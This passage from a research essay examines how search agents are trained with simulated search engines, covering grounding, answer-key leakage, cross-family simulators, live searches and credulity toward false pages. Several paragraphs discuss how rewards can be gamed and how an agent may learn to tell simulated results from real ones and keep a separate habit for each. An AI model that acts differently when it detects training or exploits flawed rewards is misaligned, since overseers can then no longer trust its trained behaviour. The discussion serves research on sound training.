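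The closest evidence from training comes from work on computer interfaces. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025), a simulator predicts the next screen after an agent's action. Before each prediction, software retrieves the most similar recorded screen and adds it to the prompt. Even a small store of recordings made the simulated screens more consistent and realistic. The paper does not test whether grounding simulated search results in a similar way would make agents better at handling surprising sources.

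Grounding also does not guarantee accuracy, because the simulator can still misstate its source. Three people judged whether 50 *DeepStress* documents, some deliberately false, were accurate, and their judgments matched the intended labels 85.5 percent of the time. Some mismatches may be the judges' mistakes.

*LiteResearcher* avoids the problem by giving the agent real pages, stored in a local collection. *MetaResearcher* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection holds about 32 million pages and served more than 73 million tool calls during training with no per-call fees. Because the pages are real, they can contradict the agent, but the developer gives up control over their quality.

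### Withholding the answer key

A developer might instead remove the answer key from the simulator's prompt. The simulator could then no longer attach the right birthplace to the wrong father, so the reward would again partly check intermediate facts. But this would close the loop further, because the simulator would often repeat the agent's mistake about the final answer. Sun and colleagues do not report a version without the key. The closest experiment is Fan and colleagues' test with a frozen copy of the agent, in which the reward stagnated or fell.

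Under *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s rule against leaking the answer, the search simulator checks in its written reasoning whether the agent's query concerns the reference answer. If not, it keeps the answer out of the snippets. A developer could use the same check to make the agent search for each fact in a chain. For the Novello question, the simulator would give the London birthplace only in response to a query about Vincent. It would need the whole chain in its prompt to do this, so this approach works best together with grounding.

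### A simulator from another model family

Using a simulator from a different model family addresses the second step, in which simulated documents rarely contradict the agent. Figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that when both models are wrong, a simulator from a different company and with a different architecture would be about 14 percentage points less likely to give the same wrong answer as the agent. In the earlier example, this would raise the contradiction rate only from 36 percent to about 42 percent.

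The additional contradictions in this example would also teach the agent little. They come from questions that both models get wrong, so the agent gains nothing by switching to the simulator's answer. It might even learn that contradicting documents are usually worthless. A simulator from a different model family helps more if it can correctly answer questions that the agent's family gets wrong, because the agent can then earn reward by accepting a correction.

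ZeroSearch provides a limited test of whether agents benefit from a simulator from another model family, since it used a Qwen simulator to train both Qwen and Llama agents. When tested with Google, its three-billion-parameter agents scored higher than counterparts trained with real search. Among agents built on base models, the lead was 1.9 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. Among instruction-tuned agents, it was 0.5 points for Llama and 3.6 for Qwen. These scores show no consistent benefit from crossing families, but they measure the agents' accuracy, not how they handle contradictions. A better test would train one agent with two equally accurate simulators from different families.

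### Adding live searches

Live searches bring in outside information at the first step and give the agent practice with real documents, which is relevant to the fourth step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* describes one such design, WebSailor-V2, which uses a simulator to test algorithms quickly and a carefully managed real environment for the final training.

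A developer could also send a random tenth of the training questions to a live search engine. At the price Sun and colleagues assume, this would cost about $59 for a ZeroSearch run, and 1,280 groups of rollouts would receive real results. If the agent held a firm false belief on 5 percent of those questions and the results corrected it, the agent could practice accepting a correction in 64 groups. By the rough standard of 35 successful groups from the puzzle experiment, a tenth might be just enough, but only if more than half of the 64 groups included at least one rollout that accepted the correction and succeeded.

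The agent might also learn to tell simulated results from real ones and develop a separate habit for each. This would be harmless if its habit for real results were good. But if all the questions run on the live engine came from one collection, the agent could associate that habit with those questions instead of with real documents. Running the same questions on both engines would reduce this risk.

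### Whether reliable documents teach credulity

The main objection to invented worlds is that an agent trained in them may go from ignoring documents that contradict it to believing whatever it reads. In SearchGym, the documents are meant to be correct and every question has an answer that search can find. The agent's memory is useless there, so the reward favors following the documents as closely as possible. The agent gets no reward for checking who wrote a page or whether another source agrees.

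Results from training on real but clean collections partly support the objection. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on unedited Wikipedia with an exact-match reward, its deference to eight false copies rose by almost 9 points. But its deference to a single false copy fell from 41.9 to 35.2 percent, so clean documents do not make an agent more credulous in every situation. None of the seven released agents in their audit came from SearchGym or *Qwen-AgentWorld*, so the effect of invented worlds is still unknown. *PhantomEnvironments* tested its agents on a cluttered collection, made by merging the documents of six question sets, and a seven-billion-parameter agent lost only 1.9 points. That test measured how well agents find the right page among many, so it does not show whether they would reject a false one.

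A credulous agent would accept a parish register that contradicted its memory, whereas the closed-loop concern is that a simulator-trained agent will not. But the credulous agent would accept a false page just as readily, and the audits suggest that search agents already accept too many of those. Training on invented worlds may therefore fix the less common fault of rejecting sources that contradict memory, but worsen the more common fault of believing false pages.

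Yu and colleagues propose adding fabricated and later-corrected articles to the training documents, but they have published only a plan for the experiments. EchoSpec's results suggest that exposure to such articles would not be enough on its own, because its agents needed examples of successful checking before the reward could strengthen that behavior.

Invented worlds are useful for this kind of training because the developer knows every fact in them. A developer could give each invented publisher its own error rate and let the agent discover which ones to trust. Checking claims against its own memory would not help the agent earn reward, but considering a publisher's record and whether independent publishers agree would. It is an open question whether an agent would apply what it learned to real newspapers and registers.
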